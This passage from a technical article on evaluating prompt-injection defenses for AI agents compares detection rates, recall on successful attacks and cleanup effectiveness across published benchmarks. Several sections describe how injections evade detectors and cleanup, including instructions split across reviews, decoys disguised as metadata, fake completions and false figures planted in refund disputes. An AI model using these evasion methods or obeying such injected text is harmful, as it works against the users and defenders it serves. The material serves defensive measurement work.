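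The count is a lower bound only if it treats every attack flagged in time as blocked. When Shavit exempted calls that only read the user's own data, such as an email search, the ASR measured at the first malicious call rose from 3.3% to 11.4%. Some attacks begin with a harmless search, which the audit now ignored, though it still caught the message or payment that followed. Measured at the first malicious call that writes or sends something, or fetches outside content, the ASR was 2.0% with or without the exemption. The 11.4% is not a lower bound because it includes attacks that a later flag would have stopped before they did any damage. Counting flags that come too late, as the LlamaFirewall rule does, may give a figure below the true ideal-blocking ASR. That figure is still a valid lower bound, but it is less informative.

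The bound also applies only to the agent and attacks that produced it. When Shavit ran the same attack against a newer agent built on GPT-5.2 with no defense, all 20 attempts failed, so there were no successful attacks for the audit to block. Twenty failures are still compatible with a true ASR of up to about 14%, but the 45.7% baseline and every figure derived from it apply to an older agent that was easier to fool.

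The assumption about unflagged inputs can also fail. Developers often install a detector along with delimiters or a warning in the prompt, and these may stop some of the attacks that the detector misses. The end-to-end ASR can then fall below A × (1 − r), because A was measured on an agent without them. Measuring the baseline with the delimiters and warnings in place avoids this, since only the detector and its response then change.

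Chance can produce a smaller violation. An LLM may follow an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so a missed attack that succeeded in the baseline run could fail when the evaluator runs the whole system. The inequality holds for average rates over many runs. With 1,000 attacks and a true rate of 4%, chance could easily produce a measured rate between about 3% and 5%, so a result of 3.5% would not refute the bound.

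### Two meanings of "upper-bound ASR"

The ideal-blocking ASR is a lower bound on the actual ASR because it assumes the best possible response to each detected attack. "Best-case ASR" or "lower bound on the ASR" is a clearer name for it than "upper-bound ASR". An evaluator might use "upper-bound ASR" to mean the ASR when the defense performs as well as it could, but readers are more likely to take it as the highest value the ASR can reach. In the example, they would then expect at most 40 successful attacks per 1,000, when there would be at least 40, and 600 if the response were useless.

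*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses "upper bound" to mean a ceiling. It computes an "upper bound on maximum ASR" for attackers who use a model to judge which of their attempts are working. In one setting, the bound is often near 100% when detected attacks are blocked, and at most 16.5% when the attacker is misdirected. A bound near 100% means the analysis can't rule out almost certain success for the attacker, not that nearly every attempt is predicted to succeed. Similarly, a best-case ASR of 4% doesn't predict that 96% of attempts will fail.

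The miss rate, 1 − d, which Jia and colleagues report for detectors, is also an upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR), but only if every detected attack is blocked. Attention Tracker's miss rate on the *LongPIBench* emails is 21%, so its ASR under ideal blocking can't exceed 21%. The end-to-end ASR can exceed the miss rate. On the benchmark's peer-review task, DataSentinel missed no attacks, but more than half of them still succeeded. Without the assumption that blocking works, the remaining upper bound is the baseline ASR, which holds only if the response to a detection never makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

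### SentryBench's theorem

Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026), in *SentryBench*, prove a result that seems to point the other way. Their benchmark covers agents that dispatch emergency responders, issue public alerts and look up citizens' records. Their defense searches untrusted text for a fixed set of suspicious patterns. If at least one pattern matches, a gate sends the agent's next consequential tool call, such as a dispatch or a public alert, to a human instead of carrying it out. The theorem says that

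ASR with the gate ≤ share of attacks that match no pattern and succeed

The theorem assumes that a flag always stops the attack, so only attacks that the detector missed can succeed. This gives an upper bound on the ASR. A × (1 − r) is a lower bound that rests on a different assumption, that missed attacks succeed as often as they did with no defense. If both assumptions hold, the end-to-end ASR equals the ideal-blocking ASR.

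The right-hand side of the theorem counts attacks that succeed with the defense running, so it is not exactly A × (1 − r). The defense also places markers around all untrusted text and tells the model never to follow instructions inside them, so it changes unflagged inputs too. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the ASR fell from 2.7% (three of 112 attacks) to zero. The published results cover only the complete defense, so they don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the markers.

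The proof holds only if the text matches a pattern, the attack needs a consequential call, and handing that call to a human counts as containment. The third condition settles part of the question by definition, because the attack counts as a failure once the call reaches a human, even if that person is a dispatcher who then approves a false alert.

The condition that an attack needs a consequential call matters more, because some of the benchmark's attacks try to stop the agent from acting. One instructs the agent to record a real emergency as resolved and send nobody. An agent that obeys may never attempt a call that the gate would intercept, so the attack could succeed even after a pattern had matched. All seven successful attacks in the experiments were of this kind. Yusuf and colleagues cite one of them, C-008, as evidence that the theorem's bound is tight. It fits the theorem because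 it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without the defense, and its text matched none of the patterns. But the inequality covers the whole benchmark only if every attack in it needs a call that the gate can hold back.

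## Whether detectors catch the attacks that would have worked

The product estimate matches the ideal-blocking ASR only if the attacks a detector misses succeed as often as attacks in general. In the few papers that check this attack by attack, the results differ between detectors that classify text and detectors that monitor an agent's actions.

### Text classifiers

*Confidently Wrong* tested three classifiers on 210 attacks from BIPIA, a public benchmark of prompt injections. Each attack added one instruction to the end of an email or table. Two small language models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, then had to summarize the document with no other defense. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. The results are in percent, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

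| Detector | Model | Success among missed attacks | Success among flagged attacks | Product estimate | Ideal-blocking ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 7B | 38 (31–46) | 46 (34–58) | 28 | 26 (20–32) |
| ProtectAI | 3B | 43 (35–51) | 43 (31–55) | 29 | 29 (23–35) |
| PromptGuard 2, large | 7B | 44 (36–54) | 37 (27–46) | 23 | 25 (19–31) |
| PromptGuard 2, large | 3B | 41 (32–50) | 45 (34–56) | 24 | 23 (18–29) |
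| PromptGuard 2, small | 7B | 42 (35–48) | 27 (0–55) | 39 | 40 (33–46) |
| PromptGuard 2, small | 3B | 44 (37–51) | 18 (0–45) | 41 | 42 (35–49) |

The product estimates follow from the paper's counts of missed attacks, which are 143 for ProtectAI, 117 for the larger PromptGuard 2 and 199 for the smaller one. Each estimate is within about two percentage points of the ideal-blocking ASR.

The intervals for missed and flagged attacks overlap in every row, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference. ProtectAI flagged only 67 attacks. On the larger model, the true success rate of flagged attacks could plausibly be from 6 points below to 22 points above that of missed attacks. Even a 22-point gap would make the product estimate wrong by only about five points.

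Other experiments in the paper suggest why the correlation is so weak. ProtectAI's score depended heavily on the text around an instruction, whereas the Qwen models' compliance depended heavily on what the instruction asked for. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document. The content of the surrounding text mattered more than its length. With 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction, the score was 0.007, and with the same amount of meaningless padding it was 0.600. The Qwen models complied every time an attack asked for emoji, but only a third to a half of the time when it asked for an encoded or translated answer.

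The close agreement in the table also depends partly on the mix of attacks, and might not hold for a different set. The 30 emoji attacks account for more than a third of the successes on the larger model, and the detectors happened to miss them at close to their overall rates. ProtectAI missed 73% of them, compared with 68% of all attacks. If it had flagged all 30, its ideal-blocking ASR would have fallen from 26% to about 16%, but its product estimate would have fallen only from 28% to 24%.

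It might not hold for a different prompt either. *BASIS* includes results for two text-only detectors on the same 500 attacks, with several versions of the developer's prompt. The model, Qwen3-32B, had to label a text as positive or negative, and each attack told it to output a fixed phrase instead. One prompt put tags around the untrusted text. A stronger one also repeated the task after the text. The paper's counts give these rates, in percent:

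| Detector | Prompt | *A* | *d* | *r* | Product estimate | Ideal-blocking ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Tags | 68.6 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| ProtectAI | Tags and reminder | 5.0 | 92.4 | 84.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| LLM detector | Tags | 68.6 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| LLM detector | Tags and reminder | 5.0 | 91.0 | 56.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The detection rate *d* stays the same because the attack texts do, but *r*, the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, changes because different attacks succeed. With the stronger prompt, 25 attacks succeeded. The LLM detector missed 11 of them but only 34 of the 475 that failed, so the product estimate is less than a quarter of the ideal-blocking ASR. ProtectAI's lower *r* comes from four misses and could be chance. A developer who improves the prompt therefore needs to measure *r* again, even if the detector hasn't changed.

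### When nearly every attack works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, describe SCOUT, a system that chooses which detectors to run on each request. To find out whether the attacks that got past a defense did any harm, they gave those attacks to an agent that had mock tools and ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the injected operation. Of 255 attacks, 59 got past a text classifier, and 56 of those succeeded. GPT-4o, used as a judge on every request, let through 29, of which 28 succeeded. All 16 that got past SCOUT succeeded.

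This is weak evidence on whether the defenses tend to miss the most dangerous attacks, because 252 of the 255 attacks succeeded with no defense. Since only three failed, at least 56 of the 59 that the classifier missed would be expected to succeed, whichever ones they were. The product estimate for the classifier is 22.9%, and the measured figure is 22.0%.

Zhang and colleagues use "ASR" for the share of attacks that get past the detector, and they conclude that it closely approximates the rate of compromise in their setting. The approximation works because their agent is so easy to fool. In *Confidently Wrong*, this definition would give ProtectAI an ASR of 68%, compared with its ideal-blocking ASR of 26% to 29%.

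### Detectors that monitor the agent

The product estimate can be far too high for a detector that looks at the agent's actions. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds traps to an agent's set of tools. The traps are fake tools that no legitimate task needs, such as `export_all_user_data`, and fake passwords and keys. The system also keeps lists of approved values, such as known bank accounts and email domains, and checks each tool call against the traps and lists before the tool runs.

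AgentShield was tested on 128 attack prompts in each of the four AgentDojo environments, or 512 runs per model. On GPT-5-mini, 125 attacks succeeded, so the baseline ASR is 24.4%. AgentShield flagged 36.5% of the runs, which gives a product estimate of 24.4% × 63.5%, or 15.5%. But the flagged runs included all 125 successful attacks, so the ideal-blocking ASR is zero. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield flagged 35.6% of the runs, and the product estimate is 16.2%. It flagged 117 of the 129 successful attacks. The other 12 are 2.3% of the 512 runs, which is the ideal-blocking ASR.

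When a model ignores an injected instruction, the agent usually makes no suspicious call for the detector to flag, so the attack lowers the detection rate without affecting *r*. On GPT-5-mini, AgentShield flagged about 16% of the failed attacks and all the successful ones. Its low overall detection rate mostly reflects how often the model resisted. A more resistant model would lower the rate further without making the detector any worse. A text classifier, by contrast, gives an email the same score whether or not the agent obeys it.

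AgentShield is better evidence for the direction of the correlation than for its size, because the paper's figures conflict. A separate comparison, also with 512 runs per model, gives an undefended ASR of 0.0% for GPT-5-mini and 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Those rates are inconsistent with 125 and 129 successes, unless the attacks or the definition of success differed. If a call to a fake tool counts as a success, part of the 100% result is also true by definition, because the same call raises the flag.

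Monitoring actions doesn't guarantee a high *r* either. Rassul and Rashid point out that an attack can avoid every check by emailing an already approved contact with an ordinary tool. The monitored behavior also has to be relevant to the attack. Known-answer detection, one of the detectors in *BASIS*, tests whether a model can still repeat a given word when the suspicious text is in its input. Qwen3-8B repeated the word whether or not there was an injection, so the detector did no better than chance. Yet 178 of 500 attacks succeeded against the same model on the sentiment task with the simplest prompt.

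*r* should also include only flags raised before the harm, as in Shavit's audit. A text classifier can flag an email before the agent reads it, but AgentShield has to wait for a tool call. It checks the call before the tool runs, so it can stop that call but can't undo an earlier one. If the agent forwards a confidential file to an approved address and then tries a fake tool, the flag comes too late to protect the file. Rassul and Rashid count alarms rather than prevented attacks, so their results don't show how many flags were early enough.

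### Predicting success before the model answers

*BASIS* proposes a detector that tries to predict which attacks will succeed, early enough to stop them. It uses the protected model's internal state during prefill, the stage when an LLM processes its whole input before it writes anything. An LLM contains many attention heads, components that determine how much weight each part of the input gets. For each head, the detector computes

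ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

Here "instructions" means the developer's prompt and "data" means the untrusted text. A value near 1 means the head is attending mostly to the developer's prompt.

Two simple classifiers, called probes, each take a weighted sum of these ratios. The existence probe is trained to tell attacks from clean inputs. The breach probe is trained only on attacks, to separate those the model followed from those it ignored. The developer gets the training labels by running the model on attacks beforehand and checking its answers. In use, the system rejects an input only if both scores pass their thresholds.

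The existence probe detected injections almost perfectly, but its score predicted poorly whether they worked, with an AUC of 0.707 (0.5 is chance). The breach probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.953. The internal signs that an injection is present evidently differ from the signs that the model will follow it.

Breach recall is the paper's name for *r*, so the paper's defended ASR is the ideal-blocking ASR. The full system rejected 170 of the 178 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B and missed eight, so breach recall is 95.5% and the defended ASR is 8 out of 500, or 1.6%. The system also rejected about 40 of the 322 attacks that would have failed, so its detection rate over all 500 attacks is only 42%. The product estimate from that rate is 35.6% × 58%, or 20.6%, about 13 times the ideal-blocking ASR.

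That error would badly distort a comparison with ProtectAI, whose product estimate on the same attacks is 2.7%. The two product estimates differ by 18 points, but the ideal-blocking figures, 1.6% for the probes and 0.4% for ProtectAI, differ by only about one. ProtectAI does slightly better, but it also flagged 89% of the attacks that the model would have ignored, compared with 12% for the probes. Rejecting those inputs can stop the user's own task.

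Breach recall averaged 93.2% across six models and four tasks, ranging from 91.4% for reading comprehension to 94.9% for sentiment. In these simple tests, the attacker tries to make the model output a phrase such as "haha pwned!", and none of the tests involve agents with tools. The system also needs the model's attention weights, so it suits developers who run their own models.

The paper tests the breach probe on new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on. It also tests whether a probe trained on one kind of attack works on the others, but only for the existence probe. The breach probe's 93% recall may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar attacks, and an attacker who knows about the probe can try to lower its recall.

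### Estimating *r*

To estimate *r*, an evaluator lists the attacks that succeed with no defense and finds the share of them that the detector flags at the threshold the developer plans to use. In the invented test from the beginning, 80 of 200 attack emails succeeded and the detector flagged 150 of the 200. Suppose it flagged 68 of the 80 that succeeded. Then *r* is 85%. The ideal-blocking ASR is 12 out of 200, or 6%, while the product estimate is 10%.

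The lists of detected attacks and successful attacks can come from separate runs if the detector is a text classifier. But if the detector monitors the agent's actions, both lists have to come from the same run, with the detector recording flags but not blocking anything, because the agent might obey an attack in one run and ignore it in another.

An evaluator who needs only the ideal-blocking ASR of one text classifier can run the agent on just the attacks that the classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues needed 59 agent runs this way, instead of 255. This method gives the product *A* × (1 − *r*), but not *A* and *r* separately. For comparing several detectors, one baseline run over all the attacks is usually more useful.

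The precision of *r* depends on the number of successful attacks, which may be much smaller than the number tested. AgentShield missed none of 125 on GPT-5-mini, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share *m* of successful attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in 125 independent attacks is (1 − m)^125. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

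(1 − m)^125 = 0.05, so m ≈ 2.4%

A quick approximation is three divided by the number of successes. With a baseline of 24.4%, a miss rate of 2.4% gives an ideal-blocking ASR of about 0.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, where AgentShield missed 12 of 129, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 5% to 16%, so the ideal-blocking ASR is between about 1.4% and 3.9%.

Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of successful attacks requires about 300 successful attacks, all of them detected. If only 5% of attacks succeed, getting 300 successes means testing about 6,000 attacks.

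Small samples also explain why results for the same defense can differ. For one sentiment prompt on Qwen3-8B, *BASIS* reports a defended ASR of 1.2% in one place and 0.6% in another. In both cases 50 of 500 attacks succeeded, and the detector missed six of those 50 in the first case and three in the second. Breach recall is therefore 88% in the first case (95% interval about 76% to 95%) and 94% in the second (about 83% to 99%).

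These intervals are valid only if the attacks are independent, and they usually aren't. The standard attacks in *BASIS* come from 18 templates. Rassul and Rashid used each of their prompts in four environments, and some of the prompts are translations. A detector that misses one version of an attack will probably miss others, so 125 successes may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. Resampling whole templates instead of single attacks gives a more realistic interval.

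When few attacks succeed, the ideal-blocking ASR can be estimated precisely even when *r* cannot. Suppose that 25 of 500 attacks work and the detector flags all 25. At 95% confidence, the ideal-blocking ASR for this kind of attack is at most about 0.6%, but *r* could be as low as 89%. If someone then finds a wording that works 60% of the time, and the detector catches only 89% of the successes, nearly 7% of the new attacks would succeed undetected.

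## From a flag to a stopped attack

Ideal blocking assumes that the response to a flag always works, but every common response can fail. Cleanup effectiveness, *c*, measures how often the response stops a flagged attack that would have succeeded.

### How each response can fail

Suppose the detector correctly flags the planted email that tells an agent to send a resignation letter. The application can then stop the whole task, which is hard for an attacker to get around if the flag comes before the agent sends the letter. But a detector that monitors tool calls may flag the attack only after the letter has gone out. Stopping the task also helps an attacker whose aim is to keep the agent from acting.

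The application can drop the email and continue the task, but the attack can still succeed if a second copy reaches the agent, perhaps in a reply that quotes the original or in the agent's stored memory. An attacker can also spread one instruction over several documents. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split an injected prompt across three product reviews and placed them next to seven genuine ones. DataSentinel, which checked one review at a time, missed 69% of the contaminated reviews, so an application that dropped only the flagged reviews would have left most of the attacker's text in place. The paper's own method, which examines the reviews in groups, missed 2%.

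Deleting only the suspicious words keeps the useful part of the email, but the cleanup has to find the right words. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, wrote attacks that disguise the real instruction as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. They tested these attacks on PromptArmor, which asks an LLM to find injections and then deletes the matching text. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 8% of standard attacks succeeded against PromptArmor, and the disguised versions succeeded in a further 64% of cases. With a decoy, a detector can flag the right document while the cleanup deletes the decoy and leaves the real instruction. The 64% may also include attacks that PromptArmor never detected.

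A second LLM can rewrite the email to leave out the attacker's instructions, but it has to read them and might follow them. It can also carry over a false statement that doesn't look like an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a refund dispute in which the platform's record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states that the authorized total is $1,074.99. A faithful rewrite would keep that false claim, so the attack would still be in the text.

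Finally, the application can ask a person to approve the action. In the refund case, the agent would ask for permission to refund $1,074.99 in a dispute about a damaged item. That request looks normal unless the screen also shows the order record, and even then a busy employee may approve it.

### The formula with cleanup

The earlier formula for an imperfect response, A × (1 − r × c), leaves out attacks that the defense helps. Including them gives

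end-to-end ASR = A × (1 − r × c) + n

The new term *n* is the share of all attacks that fail without the defense but succeed with it. The formula still assumes that the application handles unflagged inputs as it did before.

In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 attacks succeed undefended and one of the detectors flags 560 of them. Suppose the response stops 504 of those 560, so *c* is 90%. That leaves 96 of the original successes. If the defense also turns 5 of the 400 failures into successes, *n* is 0.5% and the end-to-end ASR is 101 out of 1,000, or 10.1%. The ideal-blocking ASR for the same detector is 4%.

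Cleaning up an attack that the agent would have ignored doesn't raise *c*, just as flagging one doesn't raise *r*. The share of the attacker's words that the cleanup deletes isn't *c* either, because deleting a few important words may stop an attack, and leaving a few may let it succeed.

### How the ranking can reverse

Because *r* and *c* multiply, a detector with a high detection rate can let more attacks succeed than one with a lower rate. Here are two invented defenses tested on 2,000 attacks, 1,200 of which succeed when there is no defense. Each detector flags those 1,200 at the same rate as the full set, and neither defense causes any of the other 800 to succeed.

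| | Defense X | Defense Y |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 85% |
| Cleanup effectiveness | 70% | 95% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 1,140 | 1,020 |
| Successful attacks stopped | 798 | 969 |
| Successful attacks remaining | 402 | 231 |
| Product estimate | 3% | 9% |
| End-to-end ASR | 20.1% | 11.6% |

The product estimate makes X look three times as safe as Y, but X lets through nearly twice as many attacks. Even a perfect detector would leave X with an ASR of 18%, because its cleanup is only 70% effective. To match Y, X needs cleanup that is 85% effective.

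This can't happen if both defenses have the same *c*, but giving every detector the same cleanup method may not make *c* equal. The method may work better with one detector than with another, for instance if only Y marks the suspicious words. X might also catch subtler attacks that are harder to separate from the surrounding text.

### Detection and removal measured separately

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, measured detection and removal separately and then together. They took 900 documents from a set of trivia questions and inserted instructions written for phishing, advertising or propaganda. A small text classifier decided whether each document contained an attack. One of two cleanup methods then processed the flagged documents. Sentence removal runs the same classifier on each sentence and discards the ones it flags.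 Extraction uses a separate model, trained to copy out the injected text, and deletes the longest passage in the document that matches the copy.

The results below are for a fake-completion attack on Qwen2-7B. The attack makes it look as if the model has already finished the user's task, then gives it a new one. The "formula" column sets *r* to the detection rate, *c* to the share of documents from which the cleanup removed the instruction, and *n* to zero. All figures are percentages.

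| Attack position | Cleanup | Detected | Removed | Baseline ASR | Product estimate | Formula | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sentence removal | 92.2 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| Start | Extraction | 92.2 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 4.9 | 27.4 | 26.1 |
| Middle | Sentence removal | 99.9 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Middle | Extraction | 99.9 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
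| End | Sentence removal | 99.9 | 82.7 | 96.4 | 0.1 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| End | Extraction | 99.9 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The formula comes within about three points of the measured ASR in every row, while the product estimate misses by up to 44 points. The detector caught almost every attack in the middle and at the end of a document, so the large differences there come from cleanup. Neither cleanup method is better overall, since extraction left far more successful attacks in the middle and sentence removal left more at the end.

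The same tests show a reversal similar to the one between X and Y. Chen and colleagues also trained a detector based on a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B. It detected 99.7% of fake-completion attacks at the end of a document, slightly fewer than the text classifier's 99.9%. But it was better at finding the contaminated sentences within a document, and removed 97.0% of the instructions compared with the classifier's 82.7%. The formula therefore predicts an ASR of about 3% for Qwen2-1.5B and 17% for the classifier. An end-to-end measurement supports the classifier's figure, but there is none for Qwen2-1.5B.

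The share of instructions removed can also be a poor substitute for *c*. Without the fake completion, an injected instruction at the start of a document succeeded 26.8% of the time. The detector caught 98.1% of these attacks and sentence removal took out 84.7% of the instructions, so the formula predicts about 41 successes in 900 documents, but only three attacks succeeded. Most of the instructions left after cleanup must have been ones the model wouldn't have followed. The real *c* was therefore close to 100%, not 84.7%.

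BFClass, the backdoor defense that found triggers well but often failed to remove them, is an older example of weak cleanup after good detection.

### Large drops with PromptLocate, then almost none

PromptLocate splits a contaminated text into short segments, looks for those containing injected instructions, and then looks for the attacker's accompanying data. Jia and colleagues report that deleting what it finds reduced the attack success value of an attack combining several tricks from 0.50 to 0.07 on seven language tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the value fell from 0.65 to 0.00 for banking tasks and from 0.92 to 0.05 for Slack tasks. Although PromptLocate found only 73% of the injected words in the Slack tasks, the words it deleted were evidently the ones the attacks needed.

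The 0.07 also includes cases where the model's ordinary mistakes match the answer the attacker wanted, so it doesn't mean that 7% of the attacks survived. Such matches sometimes occur when the user's task and the attacker's task are both sentiment analysis. For that pairing, the value was 0.06 even after exact removal of the injected text, and 0.09 after PromptLocate. An evaluator who computes *c* from the drop alone would count those matches as cleanup failures.

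Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, found almost no benefit from PromptLocate. Their paper proposes a rival defense, which shows untrusted text to the model as an image. For the comparison, they hid requests for unauthorized tool calls in articles, résumés, emails and code. There were 56 combinations of document task and attacker's goal, and these are the percentages in which an attack succeeded:

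| Defense | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 87.5 | 71.4 |
| DataSentinel, blocking flagged inputs | 64.3 | 69.6 | 58.9 |
| PromptLocate | 82.1 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| DataFilter, which rewrites documents | 32.1 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

PromptLocate saved one of the 56 combinations on GPT-5.4 and none on the other two models.

The two papers probably differ most in detection. In the original tests of the combined attack, DataSentinel rarely misclassified a whole document. Jia and colleagues also tested eight attacks designed to confuse PromptLocate, but they assumed that a detector had already caught them, so they measured actual cleanup after perfect detection. PromptLocate still depends on detection, because its search begins only if its own version of DataSentinel classifies the text as contaminated.

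In the later comparison, blocking everything that DataSentinel flagged still left 59% to 70% of the combinations compromised. An automated attacker had searched for the attack wordings, which are disguised as a grading requirement, a notice from the software running the test, or a note addressed only to the assistant. These wordings look quite different from the attacks used to train PromptLocate's detector.

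Missed detections don't explain the whole result. With GPT-5.4 mini, blocking protected 10 of the 46 combinations that had been vulnerable, and PromptLocate protected none. If PromptLocate's detector recognized roughly the same attacks as DataSentinel, its cleanup must have left enough of the instruction for the attacks to work.

The later paper's scoring was also stricter. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tried three wordings for each combination and counted it as compromised if any of them worked. Any call to the forbidden tool counted, even with the wrong arguments, whereas AgentDojo requires the right ones. But the three tries can't explain a result this poor. If the cleanup had an independent 50% chance of stopping each successful attempt, it would still be expected to protect at least one in eight vulnerable combinations, or about six of the 46.

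So the two papers are consistent. PromptLocate removed known kinds of attack well when detection worked, but did almost nothing against unfamiliar wordings that often escaped detection. Its 45% ASR on the *LongPIBench* emails falls between these two results.

### When detection and cleanup are one step

The two measures agree much better for the Sanitizer, a defense that Bhagwatkar and colleagues place between an agent and its tools. An LLM reads the user's request and each tool's output, then rewrites the output without any injected instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the ASR fell from 57.7% to 0.00%. The reported recall of 99.53% gives a product estimate of 0.3%.

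This agreement is partly a result of the Sanitizer's design. When the LLM recognizes an injection, it leaves the injection out of its new version instead of raising a flag for another component to act on. There are therefore fewer ways to detect an attack and then fail to remove it.

The same defense did less well on Agent Security Bench, where it lowered the ASR from 68.8% to 16.3%. This reduction of about 76% equals the product of *r* and *c* on that benchmark if the defense causes no new successes. Many of the remaining successes may not be cleanup failures, because the benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's own selection and counts any use of them as a success, even when they return harmless-looking output. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped forcing those tools on the agent, the ASR with no defense fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A recall of 99.53% on one set of attacks is therefore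 weak evidence of how the defense will perform on a benchmark that defines success so differently.

Runtime records can show more directly whether the attacker's text reached the agent. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested a component of the DRIFT defense that looks for suspicious content in tool outputs and masks it. They used a separate offline detector to help make attacks harder to notice, but they counted removals made by the running component. The offline detector receives only the email or review that carries the attack, so its result can't show what the agent received.

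All their attacks tamper with a task the user requested, such as the refund. Some give the agent an outcome to pursue, some reinterpret a figure it has read, and others misstate the current facts. The table shows the average ASR across five models, in percent. The last column gives the share of attacks that DRIFT masked completely in runs with two of those models.

| What the attack targets | ASR with no defense | ASR with masking | Relative reduction | Masked completely |
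|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | 15.0 | 2.4 | 84 | 78–85 |
| The meaning of what it reads | 12.4 | 9.5 | 23 | 26–34 |
| The current facts | 18.6 | 12.1 | 35 | 26–34 |

The relative reduction in ASR roughly follows the share of attacks masked, which suggests that masking an attack usually stopped it. The weakness was in finding the attacks. The masking component often misses a false statement about an order total, for example, because it looks like ordinary data. The same pattern held after the attacks were rewritten to be harder to notice.

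Once the text has reached the agent, a check on its tool calls is the last chance to stop the attack. The full version of DRIFT compares each call with a plan, and another defense, Progent, compares it with a policy written for the task. In a sample of runs with GLM-5, DRIFT blocked none of the 26 harmful calls the agent attempted, and Progent blocked five of 64. The calls used the tools the task needed and changed only a value, such as the amount of a refund. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT blocked three of 31 harmful calls, and Progent blocked three of 52.

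### Attacks that succeed because of the defense

The term *n* covers attacks that work only with the defense running. Cleanup can cause them in several ways. Deleting a decoy may join the words on either side into a new instruction. The Sanitizer's explanation of what it removed could put the attacker's instruction back in front of the agent if it quotes too much of it. In the refund dispute, wrongly flagging the platform's order record would remove the evidence against the buyer's claim. These mechanisms are possible, but the tests above don't measure how common they are.

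Spotlighting, a simpler defense, puts markers around tool output so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. When Zhang, Bertran and colleagues added these markers with GLM-5, the share of runs in which the agent followed attacks that reinterpret a figure rose from 7.1% to 18.6%. Apart from chance, attacks that succeeded only with the markers account for at least 11.5% of runs, and more if the markers also stopped others. Spotlighting is applied without a flag, but cleanup also changes the text an agent reads and could have similar effects.

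To measure *n*, the evaluator has to run the defense on attacks that failed without it. Rerunning only the successful ones saves time but misses every new success. It also tends to make cleanup look better than it is, because LLM agents don't behave the same way each time. As an extreme example, suppose every attack has a 50% chance of success on each run, and the defense flags every attack but does nothing to stop it. Half of the attacks succeed in the baseline run. When the evaluator reruns those with the defense on, half of them fail, so *c* appears to be 50%. Rerunning the other half would produce an equal number of new successes, so *n* would appear to be 25% and the ASR would stay at 50%.

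Running the undefended agent a second time shows how many outcomes change by chance. If 10% of the baseline successes fail on the second run, the cleanup should not be credited with stopping a similar share of them.

### Testing each part with the other made perfect

An end-to-end run shows how many attacks succeed but not whether detection or cleanup let them through. Two more runs separate the causes. The first combines the real detector with perfect cleanup by replacing every flagged document with its clean original, which the evaluator has because they inserted the attacks. The second combines a perfect detector with the real cleanup by sending every attacked document to cleanup.

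For the two invented defenses, the results would be:

| Detector | Cleanup | ASR | Defense X | Defense Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | A | 60% | 60% |
| Real | Perfect | A × (1 − r) | 3% | 9% |
| Perfect | Real | A × (1 − c) | 18% | 3% |
| Real | Real | A × (1 − r × c) | 20.1% | 11.6% |

X's developers should work on cleanup and Y's on detection. The product estimate would instead have made X look nearly finished and Y look like it needed more work.

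The run with clean originals also shows whether the scoring counts coincidences as successful attacks, as in the sentiment task. If the evaluator replaces every attacked document with its original, any runs that still count as successes are coincidences. Returning a fixed refusal for every flag would hide them.

Published tests already contain parts of this design. Blocking everything DataSentinel flags tests a real detector but assumes perfect cleanup. The test of PromptLocate's cleanup used eight attacks and assumed that all of them had been detected. *CausalArmor* also tests cleanup by itself, but it measures influence on the agent instead of attack success.

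The last row of the table follows from the two above it only if cleanup works equally well on the attacks the detector catches and on those it misses. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks succeed undefended and the detector flags 480 of these. Cleanup stops 432 of the 480, or 90%, but would stop only 24 of the 120 missed attacks, because those attacks are hard to recognize in any form. With a perfect detector, cleanup would stop 456 of the 600, or 76%. Using 76% as *c* in the formula gives an ASR of 23.5%, but only 168 attacks succeed against the real system, an ASR of 16.8%. The evaluator should therefore compute *c* from the attacks that the detector actually flags.

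Even a small test like this can correct a misleading estimate. For defense X, the evaluator could randomly select 100 flagged attacks that reliably succeed without the defense, and run only those with the cleanup in place. If the cleanup stops 70 of them, the 95% interval for *c* is about 61% to 79%. Assuming no new successes, the end-to-end ASR is then between about 15% and 25%, far above the product estimate of 3%.

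## False alarms and lost work

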